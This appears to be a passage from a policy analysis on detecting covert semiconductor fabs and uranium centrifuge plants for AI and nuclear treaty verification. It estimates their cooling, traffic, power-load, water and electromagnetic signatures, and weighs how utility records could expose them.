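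Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on finding covert data centres, partly because such sites may be difficult to detect.

Disguise can also backfire. Korda recounts how Hans Kristensen, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, started with a Chinese state television clip, not a satellite picture, and located a training area where inflatable domes covered new missile silos. The domes kept off the desert weather and hid the work from satellites, but they were distinctive. Within a month, researchers had used them to find three more silo fields with room for 320 silos. A cover works poorly once analysts can recognize it, especially if a state uses it more than once.

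### What burial does to a fab

Burial hides a building's shape but not the need to get rid of its heat. Moving phase 1's 119 MW out by air, with the air warming by 10 degrees on the way, would take

119,000,000 W / (1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/kg·K × 10 K) ≈ 9,900 m³/s.

At 10 metres a second, that flow of air would fill about 15 tunnels the size of Fordow's main hall. Water could carry the same heat through a pipe 1.2 metres wide, at 2.8 cubic metres a second. A buried fab would therefore need much the same cooling equipment on the surface as any other fab, or it would have to warm a river or lake, which thermal satellites might detect.

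On the earlier assumption, phase 1 of the fab would also need about 580 cubic metres of fresh air a second. At 10 metres a second, the intake air would nearly fill a tunnel of Fordow's cross-section. The exhaust would need a second tunnel and cleaning equipment. The 1,000-machine plant could remove all its heat by air through an opening about 1.3 metres square.

At the rates planned for Arizona, about 20 lorries a day would still bring materials or take away waste, and some 2,000 people would still arrive for work. Analysts could easily detect that much traffic with counts like those made at Natanz. They could also watch the digging. Excavating even the smaller fab, with 12,000 square metres of cleanroom, would produce about 470,000 cubic metres of broken rock if it had the same 26-metre height, some 20 times as much as Fordow's main hall.

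A buried fab would be harder to identify than one on the surface because its slab and roof would be hidden. But it might be easier to notice, since dozens of cooling tower units, a gas plant and a steady line of lorries are stranger at a mountain than at a factory. Few industries have reason to put such a plant underground, so it would attract suspicion even if analysts could not tell what it made.

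Centrifuge plants are much better suited to burial than fabs. Fordow needed only modest ventilation and a smaller power supply than many shopping centres, and the digging was its most visible sign. Other kinds of remote detection offer little help once the tunnels are complete. A large study of air, water and soil sampling across whole regions, cited by the German Foreign Office, found that gas centrifuge plants were the hardest nuclear facilities to detect.

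## What utility records can show

Utility records could expose even a small fab if inspectors can obtain and trust them. Excluding data centres, fewer than a thousand sites in the United States use as much electricity as a fab making 100,000 AI chips a year would, so inspectors could visit them all. Perhaps 140,000 sites use as much as the 1,000-machine centrifuge plant. However, a state hiding a fab probably controls the organisations that keep these records.

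### Who holds the records

The owner of a fab has to arrange power, water, sewers and gas long before production starts, and each arrangement leaves records with a different organisation. The table covers the Arizona site, and NIST is the source for most of the record holders listed. The last column is an estimate of what a foreign inspector could get without the US government's help.

| Record | Holder | Obtainable without the host's help? |
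|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Arizona Public Service, the power company | Sometimes, if regulators publish it |
| Substation load | Arizona Public Service | No |
| Water supply | City of Phoenix | Planned volume only |
| Sewer permit and flow | City of Phoenix | Permit and planned volume only |
| Air permit | Maricopa County | Yes |
| Natural gas supply | Local gas company | Planned volume only |
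| Bulk gas contracts | TSMC and two suppliers | No, though a foreign supplier's own government could ask for them |

So much information about TSMC's Arizona fab is public because the company applied for federal money, and US law required NIST to study the environmental effects before paying any. For a secret fab, every answer in the last column would be "no" unless the state had agreed to share its records.

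The grid connection request comes early, because engineers need time to build the lines and the substation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied whether US electricity data could reveal small hidden groups of AI chips. In its data, a feeder, the line that carries power from a local substation to a neighbourhood, typically peaks at about 6.5 MW. Arizona phase 1 would need as much power as 18 feeders, more than most local substations can supply, so it has to connect to the high-voltage network. A 25 MW fab would need about as much as four. The 1,000-machine plant would need 3 percent of one feeder's peak load, which an ordinary transformer of the kind that serves shops and offices could supply.

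### A flat load of 100 megawatts

Engineers describe the steadiness of a load by its load factor, the average divided by the peak. Parshall gives a typical load factor of about 0.5 for most businesses, which close at night, while a fab's is close to 1. A meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes would record about 30 megawatt-hours for phase 1 in each interval, day and night, with a slight rise on hot afternoons. Usage would climb for a year or more as workers installed tools, then stay nearly level.

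Many other sites have a flat load. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines as well as data centres and fabs. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of them drawing up to 500 MW. Some heavy users are easier to rule out, such as a steel mill with an electric arc furnace, whose load swings sharply each time the furnace melts a batch of scrap.

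Few sites of any kind use this much power, so the number of candidates is still manageable. Parshall counts about fifty US industrial sites that average 150 MW or more, all in well-documented industries such as refining, metals and chipmaking. Phase 1 alone would average just under that, but the three Arizona fabs together would exceed it.

In the same paper, Parshall assumes that a group of hidden chips can go unnoticed at a site that uses at least five times as much power as the chips do. A group of 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW, so hiding it would take a site that uses more than 16 MW. The paper's inspection figures imply about 690 such sites, and a smaller fab drawing 25 MW would be one of them. Visiting them all within two years would take about 350 inspections a year, while OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000. If only a tenth of a fab's requirements were fixed, the smallest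 fab would draw 13 MW, and the list would have to be somewhat longer to include it.

Data centres would also lengthen the list of candidate sites, but those that train AI models have a distinctive load. Kimpson, Baker and Graham explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that training alternates between heavy computing and communication about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with it. A fab's thousands of machines run on unrelated cycles, so its load should have no single rhythm. Detecting the rhythm requires a fast meter, because 15-minute readings average it out. It is also harder to detect at the site's main meter than at the chip's circuit board, and a data centre that does no training might not have it.

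### Reading power, water and sewer records together

Water records can separate a fab from a data centre with the same electrical load. Suppose a 119 MW data centre removes all its heat by evaporation. It would evaporate

119 MW × 86,400 s / 2.43 MJ/kg ≈ 4.2 million kg

of water a day, or 4,200 cubic metres. Suppose also that operators drain a quarter of the intake to stop minerals building up. The data centre would then take in 5,600 cubic metres and send 1,400 to the sewer. Phase 1 would take in three times as much and return most of it, because it uses water mainly for rinsing and cleaning.

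| Plant with a flat 119 MW load | Water intake (m³ a day) | Share sent to the sewer | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | 18,000 (planned) | 80 percent (planned) | Fluoride and ammonia in wastewater, bulk nitrogen |
| Data centre | 5,600 (estimated) | 25 percent (estimated) | Few process chemicals |
| Aluminium smelter | Low for its power use | Varies | Regular deliveries of alumina |
| Chemical complex | Varies widely | Varies widely | Large purchases of fuel and raw materials |

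A chemical complex is the hardest of these to rule out using volumes alone. Fuel records help, because phase 1 would get only about a seventh as much energy from gas as from electricity, and many chemical plants burn far more fuel than that. The sewer permit helps more, because it normally limits particular pollutants. Fluoride, ammonia and photoresist developer in the same wastewater strongly suggest a chip or display factory.

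Water and electricity records can also be checked against each other. The difference between the water supplied and the water discharged to the sewer shows how much evaporated, which gives a separate estimate of the plant's heat. If the owner understated electricity use, that estimate would be too high for the reported figure. These comparisons leave a short list of logic fabs, memory fabs and display factories.

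### 200 kilowatts among ordinary customers

The 1,000-machine plant would be one of many similar electricity users. Parshall estimates that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, and that about 235,000 sites average more than 128 kW. The paper's inspection figures imply about 21,000 sites above 1 MW. Interpolating between the 128 kW and 1 MW figures gives roughly 140,000 sites above 200 kW.

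No threshold on power demand would isolate the enrichment plant. A threshold just below 200 kW would flag more than 100,000 other customers, and one at 1 MW would miss the plant while still flagging 21,000. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion about data centres drawing 100 kW. They write that comparable US customers number in the millions, but Parshall's count suggests a few hundred thousand.

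Random inspections work better against hidden AI chips than against a centrifuge plant that draws the same power. A group of 128 H100 chips draws about 205 kW. Parshall calculates that a large covert training run would need about 18 such groups, and inspectors have to find only one. A single centrifuge plant can enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year, so inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of the 140,000 sites at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. That would take more than four years at OSHA's inspection rate.

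How steadily a site draws power is more useful than how much it draws. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, Parshall found only six whose load factor exceeded 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 140,000 sites, about 1,100 would remain. The true number is probably higher, because the sample comes mostly from campuses and has almost no factories, and cold stores, telephone exchanges and many industrial processes also run around the clock.

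This screen also works only if the plant has its own meter. Fordow was on a military base, and North Korea's newest enrichment building is inside a nuclear complex. A meter at the boundary of such a site would record only the whole site's consumption.

Utilities have found much smaller hidden loads. Parshall cites Sacramento's utility, which gave police lists of customers averaging more than 3.8 kW, and BC Hydro in Canada, which had been losing about 850 GWh a year to theft by cannabis growers. BC Hydro used about 9,000 measuring points to compare the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount it billed there. Theft eventually fell by more than 80 percent, mostly because of ordinary smart meters. Both utilities could read their own customers' meters, and the theft in Canada also left a gap between electricity supplied and billed, which a centrifuge plant that paid its bills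 would not leave.

### Electromagnetic signals from centrifuges

Habib looked for a signal that did not depend on the size of the load. The alternating current in a centrifuge's motor produces a magnetic field, which weakens with the cube of the distance. The fields of many unsynchronised motors partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of their number:

B ∝ √N / R³

where B is the field strength, N the number of machines and R the distance. Habib tested the model on a small fan motor from a computer, measuring its field at up to 28 centimetres. At the larger distances the field fell with the power 2.9, very close to the predicted 3.

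Lightning produces most of the natural noise at these frequencies. Using noise levels recorded in California and Colorado, Habib calculated that a sensor could detect 1,000 unshielded machines at 1 to 2.1 kilometres. The study's headline range of 0.5 to 3 kilometres roughly matches its results for plants of 100 to 10,000 machines. Multiplying the number of machines by ten extends the detection range by a factor of only 10^(1/6), or about 1.5.

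Metal casings reduce the range much further, to 150 metres or less for 1,000 machines with the thinner casing in the model and to under 10 metres with the thicker one. These shorter ranges are probably more realistic, because centrifuges spin inside vacuum casings.

Even without shielding, this would be a poor way to search a country. A sensor with a range of 2 kilometres covers about 12.6 square kilometres, so searching all of Iran would take some 130,000 positions. The noise measurements also exclude factories and power lines, whose noise would shorten the range in industrial areas. At best, a sensor might help check a site already under suspicion.

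Habib also tested whether a motor leaves a signal on the power line. Centrifuge plants use frequency converters to raise the mains frequency to the level the motors need, and a signal at that higher frequency might leak back into the supply. Habib ran one ordinary motor at 400 hertz and measured the line about 60 centimetres away. Habib found no obvious signal at 400 hertz, but noise rose across all the frequencies measured and roughly doubled in one band.

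Broadband noise is a weak clue because pumps, lifts and air conditioners also use frequency converters. The experiment used one motor and one-second recordings, so it does not rule out a detectable signal from a thousand motors. But detection at a substation seems unlikely, because the signal was too faint to find at 60 centimetres and the line to the substation runs through transformers and past many other customers.

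### Energy monitoring in AI verification proposals

Writers on AI treaties discuss energy monitoring mainly as a way to find data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early proposal, includes it among the methods a state could use without another state's consent, by obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. The paper cites as a precedent the work of economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth. It warns that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. National totals would not reveal a fab, because phase 1 would use about 1 TWh a year and China uses around 10,000 TWh.

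Unusual power demand is a good reason to inspect a site that might be a fab. Scher and colleagues expect an in-person inspection to be straightforward once someone has found a site with anomalously high power use. They add that states could share electricity data more easily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests estimating a data centre's computing from its energy use, but a small fab's energy use is a poor guide to its output because so much of the load is fixed. With a fixed share of 20 percent, going from 275 to 1,000 wafers a month raises power use by only 16 percent.

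Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would reveal hidden data centres, because a state could spread a training run over many 5,000-chip sites that each draw only about 6 MW. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so the same computing needs less power over time.

Splitting and efficiency gains are less serious problems for fabs. Fabs are expensive to split up, and TSMC's 5-nanometre process took about five years to achieve the efficiency gain that chips achieve in one. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips and think that tracking components such as EUV machines would probably prevent covert production for years. Utility records would matter most if a state learned to make those machines itself.

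*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower use of power meters, inside declared data centres, to check that the reported computing accounts for all the capacity in use. Its plan for finding hidden sites relies on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement. A meter inside a declared fab could help confirm that production had stopped, but could not prove it, because an idle fab still draws power.

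### When records are missing or false

Parshall's results depend on trustworthy data from a domestic grid. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an unwilling state. If the state owns the utility, an inspector may get no data. Satellites could still photograph physical equipment such as a large substation. A neighbouring country that trades electricity with the state would also have its own readings from the border.

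The records of a large load are hard to falsify because the power entering any part of a grid must equal the power leaving it, apart from losses. Parshall compared two meters on either side of a transformer at a California university and found that they tracked each other to within about 0.02 percent of the load. To hide 119 MW, officials would have to alter the readings at the fab, on the lines that supply it and at the power stations, along with the fuel records. A single meter that inspectors trusted could expose the discrepancy. A missing 0.2 MW would be much harder to notice because grids normally lose a few percent of their power.

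On-site generation would remove a fab from the utility's load data but create new evidence. A gas-fired plant with an efficiency of 50 percent would burn

119 MW × 24 h / 0.5 ≈ 5,700 MWh

of gas a day, about 14 times as much as NIST expects phase 1 to use for other purposes. It would need a large pipeline and exhaust stacks. Parshall points out that American sites with their own generation also leave traces in monthly generation reports, emissions records and production statistics.

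A reactor would avoid the need for a gas supply. Scher and Thiergart write that US naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts each, enough for a fab in some cases. But a reactor releases at least twice as much heat as electricity, which would add greatly to the heat a fab already has to remove. The 1,000-centrifuge plant could run on one diesel generator, as Kemp observed, and its main trace would be fuel deliveries.

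Water recycling will probably be the first thing to make utility records less useful for identifying ordinary fabs. NIST expects evaporation to be the only water loss once the Arizona reclamation plant is running. Phase 1 would then take in about a quarter as much city water and send almost nothing to the sewer, so its water records would look much more like a data centre's. The evaporated water would still indicate the heat, and lorries would still carry away sludge and salts. Bulk gas contracts would become more important evidence, because a data centre doesn't need them.
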